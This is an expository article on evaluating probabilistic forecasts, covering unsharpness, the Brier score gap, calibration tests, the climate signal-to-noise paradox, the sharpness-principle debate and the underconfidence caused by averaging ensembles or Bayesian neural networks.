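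The author distorted the ideal forecasts in two ways. He multiplied the log odds of each forecast by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 to make forecasters over- or underconfident. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a factor below 1 pulls every forecast towards one half. He also added random noise to the log odds to make forecasters erratic.

Over- and underconfidence changed the expected score much more than the realised one. With a factor of 0.6, the expected score rose from 0.167 to about 0.204, while the realised Brier score rose only to about 0.173. Noise affected the realised score somewhat more than the expected one. It also made the forecasts overconfident, because random shifts in log odds push some forecasts further towards 0 or 1 than the evidence supports. When the author added noise to the probabilities instead of the log odds, the effect on the expected score almost disappeared.

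The gap also depended on how hard the questions were. Confidence errors produced the largest gap on easy questions, where the true probability was near 0 or 1, and noise produced the largest gap on hard ones. Two equally timid forecasters can therefore have different gaps if they answered different questions.

The post concludes that the scores are easiest to interpret when they differ. A low realised score with a high expected one points to an underconfident forecaster on fairly easy questions, while a high realised score with a low expected one points to an overconfident forecaster on fairly hard questions. If both scores are high, the forecaster may be excellent and the questions hard, or she may be giving every question about 50%. The post also warns that the gap between the two scores is not a proper score, because a forecaster could get a gap of zero by always saying 50%. One reader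 commented that he had already proposed a similar measure, "Points Relative to Your Expectation".

### Testing forecasts of whole distributions

The comparison also works for forecasts of quantities. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, apply it to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as growth, inflation and interest rates. They draw thousands of outcomes from the forecast distribution, score the forecast against each one, and average the scores to get the expected score, the counterpart of U. They then subtract this from the realised score in each period and test whether the average difference is zero. They call this the entropy test because the expected score is a generalised form of entropy.

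They propose a second test, based on where each realised score ranks among the simulated ones. If the forecasts are calibrated, the realised score should fall in each tenth of the ranked simulated scores about a tenth of the time. This test can detect a forecaster who is often much too cautious and sometimes much too bold, even if her average difference is zero.

Their simulations show when each test works better. In one, the forecasts covered two quantities over 200 periods, and the true standard deviation was 10% larger than forecast. The entropy test with the logarithmic score detected the problem in 71% of runs and the second test in 51%. In another, the forecasts covered ten quantities and had the right variances and correlations but understated how often extreme outcomes occur. The entropy test rejected these forecasts in 6% of runs, barely more than its false alarm rate of 5%, while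 the second test rejected them in every run.

They then tested two models of the US economy on quarterly data from 1965 to 2021. One let the volatility of the economy change over time and the other kept it constant. The entropy test did not reject the constant model at any forecast horizon, with all p-values above 5%. The second test rejected it at every horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2%. The constant model had been overconfident before the mid-1980s, when the economy was volatile, and underconfident in calmer periods such as the 1990s. These errors offset each other in the average. The paper calls this a "blind spot" of the entropy test and recommends plotting the difference over time.

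Such a plot can also show a model becoming too cautious. In the second quarter of 2020, US output fell at an annualised rate of 37.7%. The model with changing volatility had given a fall that large almost no probability. It then widened its forecasts so much that its next few realised scores were far better than expected, and the differences between realised and expected scores were among the lowest in the sample.

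### The signal-to-noise paradox

Climate scientists have debated for more than a decade whether their models are underconfident. To forecast a season or a decade, a forecasting centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. Averaging the members cancels much of their random variation and leaves the signal, the part that is predictable within the model.

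If the model is right, the real climate behaves like another ensemble member, so the ensemble average should correlate with reality about as well as it does with a single member. In several forecasting systems, it has correlated better with reality. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) describes this as a model predicting reality better than it predicts itself. The usual measure is the ratio of predictable components, which is the ensemble average's correlation with observations divided by its correlation with single members. A ratio above 1 indicates the signal-to-noise paradox.

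A numerical example makes the paradox easier to understand. Suppose a winter climate index has a variance of 1, of which 0.36 is predictable. A model reproduces the predictable part at half its true amplitude, so its signal has a variance of 0.09, and random differences between members account for the other 0.91. With a very large ensemble, the average correlates 0.6 with the real index and 0.3 with the members, so the ratio of the two correlations is 2. The spread of the members implies a mean squared error of 0.91 for the ensemble average. The actual error is 0.73, with 0.64 from the unpredictable part and 0.09 from the missing half of the signal. The gap between the actual and implied errors is −0.18, so the model is underconfident.

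Forecasters may need large ensembles to extract a signal that is too weak in each member, according to *A statistical perspective on the signal–to–noise paradox*. In slides for a climate research workshop, Smith (2020) describes models whose signal-to-noise ratio is too small as "under-confident" and warns that they give inaccurate estimates of the probability of extremes, especially around the North Atlantic.

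Researchers don't agree on the cause, or on how much of the effect is real. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where nearly 40 scientists discussed the paradox. Some researchers propose physical causes, such as models responding too weakly to tropical weather or poorly representing the exchange between air and sea. Others put more weight on statistical explanations, because seasonal forecasts can be checked against only a few dozen past winters.

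In *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, Roberts and Vitart (2024) found that the answer depended on the sample. They studied how a model from the European weather centre ECMWF forecasts the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects winter weather in Europe. With 100 members and 80 start dates from 2001 to 2020, the ratio for winter forecasts averaged over days 16 to 45 was about 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.9. With 10 members and 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023, it was about 1. If the model had a constant fault, it should have been easier to see in the larger sample. Roberts and Vitart suggest that both chance and real changes between periods may play a role.

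The estimate also depends on ensemble size. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) shows that the original method underestimates the ratio, because an average over a few members still contains noise. In the example with a true ratio of 2, an ensemble of 10 members would give about 1.0 and one of 50 members about 1.7, so a small ensemble could hide the paradox entirely. Another common method overestimates the ratio if it uses more members for the correlation with observations than for the correlation with members. Roberts gives a formula that corrects for ensemble size.

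### Self-scores

Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, restate the paradox in terms that also apply to yes-or-no events. They define a forecast's self-score as its average score if outcomes were drawn from the forecast itself, which for the Brier score is U. They divide this by the self-score of the average forecast, then do the same for the recalibrated forecast. The paradox occurs if the first ratio is larger than the second, because the forecasts then imply less skill, relative to their own average, than they could achieve after recalibration.

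For the five rain forecasters, the average forecast equals the base rate, so the comparison reduces to U divided by the within-group variance. This ratio is 0.195/0.150 = 1.3 for E, which indicates underconfidence. It is 0.075/0.150 = 0.5 for D and 1 for the three calibrated forecasters.

Bröcker and Bach stress that the ensemble average is better at predicting reality than at predicting the model's own members only in a relative sense. The error has to be compared with how much the real climate varies, and the model's climate may vary by a different amount. In one of their simulations, the paradox appears without a score gap. The ensemble average carries 60% of the true signal, and they set the spread of the members to match its actual error. The expected and realised squared errors are therefore both 0.71, and the gap is zero. The ratio of predictable components is still 1.52, because the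 members vary less in total than reality does. Restoring the signal to full strength would lower the error to 0.65, even though the gap is already zero.

They also analysed 25-member forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation for the winters from 1981 to 2009. The classical ratio was 1.29, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 2.20. The self-score ratio, based on the CRPS, was 1.02, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.20. They conclude that these data give no evidence of the paradox, and that the self-score ratio is much more informative because its interval is much narrower. But the two ratios are on different scales, so the widths of their intervals can't be compared directly. In the simulation with a classical ratio of 1.52, the self-score ratio was 1.17. That value lies inside the interval for the real data, so 29 winters are too few to rule out a paradox of that size.

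### What a gap of zero can hide

A model that always gives a probability of 0.5 has a gap of zero even if the event happens 90% of the time. Spiegelhalter's z is undefined in this case, because every 1 − 2p is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Excessive caution is nearly as hard to detect in models that stay very close to one half. If a model always gives 0.51 and the event happens 90% of the time, the gap is only −0.008.

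The gap can also be zero when every forecast is off by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half, and it rains on 30% of the first group and 90% of the second. She understates the chance of rain by ten percentage points every day. Her 0.2 forecasts are too extreme and add 0.03 to the gap, while her 0.8 forecasts are too timid and subtract 0.03, so the total is zero. Comparing her average forecast of 0.5 with the base rate of 0.6 would reveal the error.

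This happens because the gap measures how extreme each forecast is relative to one half, not to the base rate. If 10% of patients develop a disease, a model that gives everyone a 5% risk has a gap of +0.045, and one that gives everyone a 20% risk has a gap of −0.06. The first looks overconfident and the second underconfident, but neither distinguishes between patients, and the problem with both is that their average risk is wrong. The gap measures caution relative to the base rate more cleanly when the average forecast matches the base rate, because the first term of the split is then zero.

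A forecaster could also deliberately make errors that cancel out. A reader of the Metaculus post imagined an oracle who hates Odysseus, gives him a misleading forecast, and misleads someone else in the other direction to keep her record looking calibrated. The author replied that forecasters have little reason to do this if they are judged mainly by a strictly proper score, since faking calibration would worsen that score.

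Knüppel and colleagues point out that whether a forecaster counts as underconfident can depend on the score. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.99 to events that happen 97% of the time and 0.7 to equally many events that happen 80% of the time. Under the Brier score her gap is −0.010, so she looks underconfident. Under the logarithmic score it is +0.004, so she looks overconfident, because that score penalises her small error near certainty much more heavily.

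Forecaster A, who states the base rate every day, also has a gap of zero. Her z is 0 and her self-score ratio is 1. She would also pass both of Knüppel and colleagues' tests, whose null hypothesis is that nobody could improve a forecast using only the information it contains. But her Brier score is 0.210, compared with 0.150 for B over the same days.

The score gap distinguishes E from A even though both give vague forecasts. E has B's information but understates what it implies, so the outcomes are more predictable than her forecasts suggest. A never separated the wet days from the dry ones, so her forecasts contain no information that she could state more boldly. The analyst needs B's forecasts for the same days, or the evidence that A ignored, to find out that A could do better.

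## When does lower unsharpness not mean a better forecast?

Forecaster B has a lower U than forecaster A (0.150 against 0.210). We can infer that B is the better forecaster because both are calibrated and both covered the same 1,000 days. An uncalibrated forecaster may have a low U only because they exaggerate, and a forecaster who covered different days may have had easier ones. Even when both conditions hold, some listeners will be better off with the forecaster whose U is higher.

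### Exaggeration lowers U

The formula for U doesn't include outcomes, so a forecaster can lower U by exaggerating, as D did with B's information. Suppose B pushes each forecast further from one half by multiplying its log odds by a factor greater than 1. It still rains on 10% of the days in her drier group and 60% of the days in her wetter group.

| Factor | Forecasts | U | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
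| 1 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.012, 0.692 | 0.092 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.001, 0.771 | 0.071 | 0.168 |
| No limit | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.220 |

In the last row she claims certainty every day. Her U is the lowest possible, but her Brier score is worse than the 0.210 of forecaster A, who knows only the base rate. A moderate exaggeration, doubling the log odds, cuts her U by more than a third and worsens her Brier score by only 0.008. Someone who picked the sharpest of several similar models would therefore probably pick an overconfident one.

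The Brier score doesn't always reveal exaggeration either. Hoessly describes two models that forecast 0 and 25% for an event with a 10% chance. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and the second 0.1125, even though many people would prefer the model that didn't rule the event out. The first model also has a lower U, at 0 compared with 0.1875. The logarithmic score reverses the ranking, because forecasting 0 for an event that can happen has an infinite expected penalty.

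### Easy questions and rare events lower it too

U also depends on which questions the forecaster was asked. Suppose forecasters J and K answer 100 questions each from a large pool. On easy questions the true chance is 5% or 95%, and on hard ones it is 40% or 60%. J always knows the true chance and K knows less, but both are calibrated. K confuses the two kinds of easy question one time in 18, so she says 10% or 90% on those. She can't tell the two kinds of hard question apart, so she says 50% on those.

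| Forecaster | U on easy questions | U on hard questions | Easy and hard questions answered | Overall U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 20 and 80 | 0.202 |
| K | 0.09 | 0.25 | 80 and 20 | 0.122 |

K is less sharp on both kinds of question, but her overall U is much lower because she answered mostly easy ones. Comparing their Brier scores would be misleading in the same way, because a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score equals U.

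U can also be low just because an event is rare. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,395 patients with respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* was found in 15.41% of them and the whooping cough bacterium in 0.27%. Forecasting these rates for every patient gives a U of 0.130 for the first and 0.0027 for the second. The second U is nearly fifty times lower, but neither forecast helps identify which patients are infected.

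Hu and colleagues trained models to predict each infection from information such as age, season and type of specimen. For the 18 pathogens common enough to model, they report an average Brier score of 0.0838, only slightly better than the 0.0847 a forecaster would get by stating each pathogen's overall rate for every patient.

The comparison is probably worse than that, because the baseline of 0.0847 doesn't fit the study's listed infection rates. Averaging p(1 − p) over the same 18 rates gives 0.038, so the models' Brier score of 0.084 was more than twice the score from always forecasting each pathogen's overall rate. The models did worse than those rates on all 18 pathogens, including *Haemophilus influenzae*, where they scored 0.189 against 0.130. A score of 0.084 is poor for events this rare, although it is well below the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

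The likely cause is the training method. To stop the models from ignoring rare infections, Hu and colleagues weighted each positive case by the number of negatives per positive. A model trained this way behaves roughly as if half the patients were infected, so its probabilities come out too high. For *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which 2.9% of patients had, the models scored 0.0845, while forecasting the overall rate for every patient would have scored 0.028. The models' calibration loss must be at least the difference, 0.0565, which is the penalty for being off by 24 percentage points on every patient. The models ranked patients fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.77, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the models might help decide whom to test first but not tell patients their risk.

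Dividing U or the Brier score by the base-rate variance adjusts for rare events but not for how hard the event is to predict. In each of Hoessly's three populations, half the people have the event, so the divisor is always 0.25. Perfect models would still get adjusted values of 1, 0.67 and 0, depending only on how widely the true risks are spread. Hoessly therefore advises against comparing even the adjusted scores across datasets.

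Comparisons between populations can be even more misleading when incidence differs. In one of Hoessly's simulations, predictions with errors of up to 0.1, in a population where most risks were low, usually had better Brier scores than predictions that gave people's true probabilities of smoking. Comparing models across populations can also hide bias, as an example adapted from the same paper shows. One model gives two patients their true risks of 0.3 and 0.7, so its U and its expected Brier score are both 0.21. A second model, in a different population, gives 0.4 and 1 to patients whose true risks are 0.2 and 0.8. Its U is 0.12 and its expected Brier score is 0.20, so it looks better on both measures even though it overstates every risk by 20 percentage points.

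### Different users need different forecasters

Suppose two forecasters cover the same days and are both perfectly calibrated. It rains on half the days. Forecaster G gives a 0.25 chance of rain on half of all days and 0.75 on the other half. Forecaster H gives 0 on a quarter of all days and 2/3 on the rest. G's unsharpness (U) is 0.188 and H's is 0.167, so H is sharper.

An umbrella seller decides each morning whether to open his stall. Opening costs 0.7 and brings in 1 if it rains, so he should open when the chance of rain is above 0.7. If he follows G's forecasts, he opens on the days when G forecasts 0.75 and makes an average of 0.05 on each, or 0.025 per day over all days. If he follows H's forecasts, he never opens and earns nothing, because her forecasts never go above 2/3.

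Another seller pays only 0.1 to open. G's forecasts never drop below 0.25, so he opens every day and makes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.400 per day, the same as he would make without any forecast. With H's forecasts he can stay home on the quarter of days that are certain to be dry, which saves him 0.025 per day and raises his profit to 0.425.

| Cost of opening | Profit per day with G | Profit per day with H | Profit per day knowing only the base rate |
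|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

H is better for every seller whose cost is below 0.5, and G is better for every seller whose cost is between 0.5 and 0.75. Neither forecaster refines the other, so neither can be best for everyone.

U still tells us something about the two. A seller with cost c opens if the forecast p is above c, and then expects to make p − c. Averaged over all costs between 0 and 1, his expected profit from a forecast of p is p²/2. The average profit across such sellers is therefore 0.156 with G and 0.167 with H. Since U is the average of p minus the average of p²,

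U = average forecast − 2 × average profit.

If two forecasters are calibrated on the same events, the one with lower unsharpness (U) is more useful on average to users whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the other forecaster may be better for an individual user, depending on that user's cost.

Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, treats one forecast as better than another if acting on it gives the user higher expected utility. He shows that the utility a user gets by acting on a forecast is a proper score, because nobody expects to do better by acting on probabilities they don't believe. The first seller's profit is therefore a proper score, and it ranks G first, while the Brier score ranks H first.

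Small errors near a user's threshold can matter a great deal. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) points out that common measures of miscalibration change gradually with the forecast, while a decision-maker's best action changes abruptly. Suppose H says 0.71 instead of 2/3. Her calibration loss is only 0.001, and her U improves from 0.167 to 0.154. But the seller with a cost of 0.7 now opens on three days out of four and loses 0.025 per day on average, while the seller with a cost of 0.1 is unaffected.

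### Four forecasters who pass the same check

The rule "maximise sharpness subject to calibration" is meant to make it safe to rank forecasters by sharpness, because it excludes those who exaggerate. Whether it works depends on the definition of calibration, which is fairly clear for yes-or-no events. But statisticians have several definitions for forecasts of whole distributions, and they have argued about the rule since 2007.

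The usual check at that time was the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that tomorrow will be no warmer than 15 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 15, the PIT value is 0.8. If her forecast distributions are right, her PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues call a forecaster probabilistically calibrated if her PIT values spread evenly in this way.

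In their bell-curve simulation, all four forecasters had PIT values that looked evenly spread.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The right curve | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | The same wide curve every time | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | An even mix of the right curve and a copy moved 1 unit up or down at random | 3.68 | 0.63 |
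| Hamill's | At random, the right curve moved up by 0.5, moved down by 0.5, or made 1.3 times as wide | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The fourth forecaster comes from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who warned in 2001 about relying on the PIT. Every forecast this forecaster makes is wrong, but the errors offset one another so well that her PIT distribution is never more than about 0.003 away from uniform.

Gneiting and colleagues proposed a second check, marginal calibration, which compares the average of the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster both fail it because their average forecast is too spread out. The climatological forecaster passes both checks, so only a measure of sharpness or a proper score shows how much worse she is than the ideal forecaster.

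In the same simulation, the rule would lead to a poor choice if the ideal forecaster were not available. Only the climatological forecaster would then pass both checks, so she would be selected even though she has the worst CRPS of the four. The two disqualified forecasters have useful information about the centre and distort it only slightly.

### Mitchell and Wallis's objection

The econometricians Mitchell and Wallis argued in *Evaluating density forecasts* that this example has unrealistic features and is a weak basis for calling existing calibration checks inadequate. They gave a different example, in which existing statistical methods could tell the competing forecasts apart, and concluded that forecasters don't need a separate sharpness criterion.

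One of Mitchell and Wallis's complaints, as Tsyplakov describes it in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (2011), is that the simulated outcomes are unrelated from one round to the next, unlike inflation or temperature. During a warm spell, outcomes will fall in the upper part of the climatological forecaster's curve for several days in a row, so her PIT values will be related over time even though they are evenly spread overall. Mitchell and Wallis therefore ask for PIT values that are both evenly spread and independent, which they call complete calibration. A forecaster who ignores the recent past will usually fail this test.

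Tsyplakov agrees that the test is the right one for forecasting a series one step ahead from its own past. In that setting, a forecaster's PIT values are evenly spread and independent if and only if she makes the best use of the past. But the test is too weak if the forecasts could draw on other information, such as a second series, because a forecaster who ignored or misused that series might still pass.

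He also doubts that analysts can always detect dependence in practice. He constructs a series in which each value depends on the one before. To get today's value, he converts yesterday's to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a large whole number, keeps only the part after the decimal point, converts the result back to the scale of a bell curve and adds a little noise. The series looks like pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster who issues that same bell curve every day passes ordinary PIT tests. Someone who knew how the series was built could issue curves with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. Comparing the two forecasters' average scores would reveal the difference at once.

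He therefore thinks Mitchell and Wallis rely too much on tests, though he shares their doubt about sharpness as a separate criterion. A proper score already combines sharpness and calibration, so an analyst who uses one can choose the forecaster with the best average score.

### A forecaster sharper than the truth

Gneiting and colleagues stated their principle "deliberately" loosely and offered two readings of it. The strong reading is that a forecaster who maximises sharpness subject to sufficiently strict calibration must be the ideal forecaster. The weak reading is that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster is sharper than the ideal one. They proved the weak reading for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time, and showed that probabilistic calibration alone is not enough for it to hold in general.

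Their counterexample can be illustrated with invented numbers. The temperature, measured from the seasonal normal, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees on odd days and 1 degree on even days. Each day a forecaster issues an equal mix of two bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 2 degrees on odd days and 5 and 1 degrees on even days.

Her odd-day forecasts are too narrow, so too many PIT values land near 0 and 1. Her even-day forecasts are too wide, so too many land near 0.5. Together the PIT values are exactly evenly spread, so she passes the standard check. The average variance of her forecasts, which is the counterpart of U for temperatures, is 32.5, while the average variance of the true distributions is 50.5. By this measure she is much sharper than a forecaster who knows the true distributions.

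She would fail Mitchell and Wallis's test in this case, because the two kinds of PIT value alternate and so are not independent. If the two kinds of day instead come in random order, and she learns each morning from another source which kind it is, her PIT values are also independent, so she passes their test too.

Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, claimed to prove that probabilistic calibration is enough for the weak principle, which contradicts the counterexample. The mistake is in a step where Pal picks a day at random, takes its PIT value, and treats that value as unrelated to the day. In the example they are closely related, because a PIT value near 0 or 1 probably comes from an odd day. Pohle notes that the proof was wrong, and Pal (2010) published a one-page correction, *Amendments and Corrections*, in *Biometrika*.

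The size of the violation also depends on the measure of sharpness. Machete, who also examined the weak principle, had reservations about using variance. The two-day forecaster's average standard deviation is 5.4 degrees, compared with 5.5 for the true distributions, so by this measure her forecasts are hardly sharper.

### Auto-calibration settles most of the argument

Tsyplakov mainly criticizes both sides for not defining calibration properly. He proposes a definition he calls auto-calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever she issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The two-day forecaster is not auto-calibrated, because her odd-day forecast has a standard deviation of 7.2, but the outcomes when she issues it have a standard deviation of 10.

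With this definition, the sharpness principle takes two steps to prove. Whenever an auto-calibrated forecaster issues a distribution, the outcomes behave like draws from it, so her average score on those occasions is the distribution's self-score. Averaging over all her forecasts,

expected score = expected self-score.

For yes-or-no events and the Brier score, this means that a calibrated forecaster's expected score equals U. The ideal forecaster has the best expected score under any proper score because she uses all the available information correctly. She is also auto-calibrated, so she has the best expected self-score of any auto-calibrated forecaster, which makes her the sharpest of them.

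Pal's inequality also holds under this definition. The average variance of an auto-calibrated forecaster's distributions is the average variance that remains in the outcomes once someone knows her forecast. Knowing all the other available information as well can't increase that average.

The rival definitions give the sharpness rule different amounts of work to do.

| Kind of calibration | Condition | Can sharpness rank the forecasters who pass? |
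|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | PIT values evenly spread | No, the two-day forecaster is sharper than the truth |
| Complete | PIT values evenly spread and independent | No, she passes if the kinds of day come in random order |
| Marginal | Average forecast matches the distribution of all outcomes | No, a forecaster who reverses the sign of the centre passes and is as sharp as the ideal one |
| Auto-calibration | Outcomes after each forecast follow that forecast | Yes, in the order given by the chosen proper score |
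| Ideal | Outcomes follow the forecast, given all available information | There is nothing to rank, because only one forecast passes |

Mitchell and Wallis are right if calibration means ideal calibration, because a forecaster who achieves that is already as sharp as she can be. If it means auto-calibration, Gneiting and colleagues are right, because the climatological forecaster is also auto-calibrated and only her lack of sharpness distinguishes her from better forecasters. For yes-or-no events, auto-calibration is the same as ordinary calibration, so U ranks calibrated forecasters in the same order as the Brier score when they forecast the same days.

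G and H are both auto-calibrated, so auto-calibration doesn't decide between them. The proof compares forecasters by their self-scores under one chosen proper score, and only the ideal forecaster is guaranteed to be sharpest under every proper score.

### Pohle's case for resolution

A proof about auto-calibrated forecasters is of limited help in choosing between real ones, who are seldom perfectly calibrated. Pohle argues that real forecasters often have to choose between using more information and staying calibrated. An economist could forecast inflation from past inflation alone, or add wages, oil prices and interest rates. The larger model probably contains more useful information, but it has more parameters to estimate, and errors in those estimates make the forecasts miscalibrated. The sharpness rule can't be used to weigh the extra information against the miscalibration, because it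 excludes any forecaster who isn't perfectly calibrated.

Pohle's forecaster, who reads the predictable part of the temperature off a noisy instrument, can become less sharp and forecast better. If she takes the reading at face value, she issues curves with a variance of 1 and her mean squared error is 1.5. If she learns from her record to multiply each reading by two thirds and widen her curves to a variance of 1.33, her mean squared error falls to 1.33, although she is now less sharp by the counterpart of U. Her resolution is still 0.67 because she has the same information as before.

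Pohle's alternative, weighing resolution against calibration loss, needs both terms. The forecaster who knows the predictable part exactly but reverses its sign has a resolution of 1, the same as one who gets the sign right. Her mean squared error is 5, against 1 for the other forecaster and 2 for someone who always forecasts the seasonal normal. The difference of 4 between the first two is her calibration loss. Unlike the score alone, the two terms show why a forecaster scores badly.

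Pohle applied this to economic forecasts. The average forecasts of US inflation and growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, showed no signs of miscalibration. They were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one because they lost resolution. In the Bank of England's probability forecasts, resolution fell towards zero at most points of the distribution as the horizon lengthened, and after that miscalibration often rose. The sharpness rule would have disqualified those longer-range forecasts without evaluating them further.

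Pohle analysed the Bank's forecasts one quantile at a time because resolution is hard to estimate for whole distributions. Analysts will probably keep reporting sharpness because it is easier to compute, but a proper score is safer for ranking forecasters because it stays valid when they are not calibrated.

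## Why do uncertainty-aware models lose sharpness, and can it be restored?

A forecaster who stays calibrated can lose sharpness only by becoming worse at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty-aware models can also lose sharpness through the way they combine forecasts, and this loss is often reversible.

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it gives each case one probability. Most uncertainty-aware networks average several probabilities for each case. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights, draws many sets of weights from it and averages the resulting probabilities. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from a handful of networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with a random selection of its units switched off each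 time, and averages the results.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose two models give the same event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Their values of p(1 − p) are 0.24 and 0.09, which average 0.165. The average forecast is 0.75, and its p(1 − p) is 0.1875. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance between the two forecasts, since each is 0.15 away from their average. Writing p̄ for the average over any number of models,

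p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between the models.

This is the same formula that split U into the average forecast and the spread of the forecasts over many days, applied here to many models and one case. The models' average forecast is therefore never sharper than the models are on average, and it is equally sharp only if they all agree.

The two terms on the right are the usual split of a model's uncertainty. The first, often called aleatoric, is uncertainty about the event, which would remain even if we knew which model was right. The second, often called epistemic, is uncertainty about the model, which more data can reduce. The averaged forecast doesn't show how much of each it contains. For example, two models that both forecast 0.75 have the same average and the same U as the pair above.

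*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) gives the same split for every proper score. Under the logarithmic score, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 have an average entropy of 0.499. Their disagreement adds 0.063, which brings the total to 0.562, the entropy of the averaged forecast of 0.75.

### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

Averaging also improves the score that the forecasts actually get. If the event happens, the squared errors of 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.085, while the squared error of 0.75 is 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.585 and 0.5625. The gain is 0.0225 either way, which is again the variance between the models. Krüger proves that the gain doesn't depend on the outcome for a family of scores that includes the Brier score and the CRPS. The logarithmic score is not in this family, and its gain is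 0.020 if the event happens and 0.223 if it doesn't.

So disagreement between models raises U and lowers the Brier score by the same amount. If D is the variance between the models, averaged over all cases, then

score gap of the average = average score gap of the models − 2D.

If every model is calibrated, each has an expected score gap of zero, and their average has an expected gap of −2D, so the average is underconfident unless the models always agree. Krüger credits the finding for yes-or-no events to a 2010 paper by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that Stephen Hora had proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is never calibrated.

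Forecaster E is an example. Averaging A's constant 0.30 with B's 0.1 and 0.6 gives E's forecasts, 0.2 and 0.45. A and B are both calibrated, and D is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015.

| Forecaster | U | Brier score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Mean of the two rows above | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |
| E | 0.195 | 0.165 | −0.030 |

E's Brier score is better than the mean of A's and B's but worse than B's. Averaging forecasts guarantees a Brier score at least as good as the members' mean score, but it can be worse than the best member's.

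*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, warns that seeking out diverse forecasters can harm a combined probability forecast, because disagreement makes the average less sharp and may make it underconfident. This is consistent with Krüger's result that, among models of a given quality, more disagreement gives the average a better Brier score. Disagreement harms the average's calibration, which an analyst can often repair afterwards, but it improves the score even before the repair.

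This doesn't imply that uncertainty-aware networks are underconfident, because their members usually aren't calibrated. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally plausible values for an event's true chance, 0.6 and 0.9. A model that picks one of them at random as its forecast has an average U of 0.165 and an expected Brier score of 0.21, so it is overconfident by a gap of 0.045, which is exactly 2D. The average forecast, 0.75, has a U and an expected Brier score of 0.1875, so its gap is zero. In an ideal Bayesian network, each draw of the weights is likewise overconfident because it leaves out the other draws, and averaging removes exactly that overconfidence. After averaging, a real network is overconfident if its members' average gap is above 2D and underconfident if it is below.

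### Priors, focal loss and label smoothing

Like averaging, the prior in a Bayesian model can pull probabilities inward. The prior is the distribution the model starts from before any data arrive. Suppose it rained on 9 of the 10 muggy days on record. A model whose prior treats every chance of rain between 0 and 1 as equally likely will forecast 10/12, or 0.83, for the next muggy day. With 900 wet days out of 1,000 it will forecast 0.90, because the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. The forecast of 0.83 is justified if the prior is right. Among many towns whose true chances were evenly spread between 0 and 1, those with 9 wet days out of 10 would have an average chance of 0.83, so a forecast of 0.9 for them would be overconfident. In a neural network the prior usually favours weights near zero, and small weights keep the forecasts close to one half.

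Two changes to the training method have a similar effect without using a prior belief. Label smoothing trains the network on targets of 0.95 for an event and 0.05 for a non-event, instead of 1 and 0. If the true chance is q, the best forecast under the logarithmic score is then 0.05 + 0.9q. Focal loss multiplies each case's logarithmic score by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability the model gave to the right answer. This gives less weight to cases the model already gets right with confidence, so the model gains little by becoming more confident about them. The table shows the forecasts that minimise each loss for a yes-or-no event, with γ = 2.

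| True chance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast under label smoothing | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Best forecast under focal loss | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

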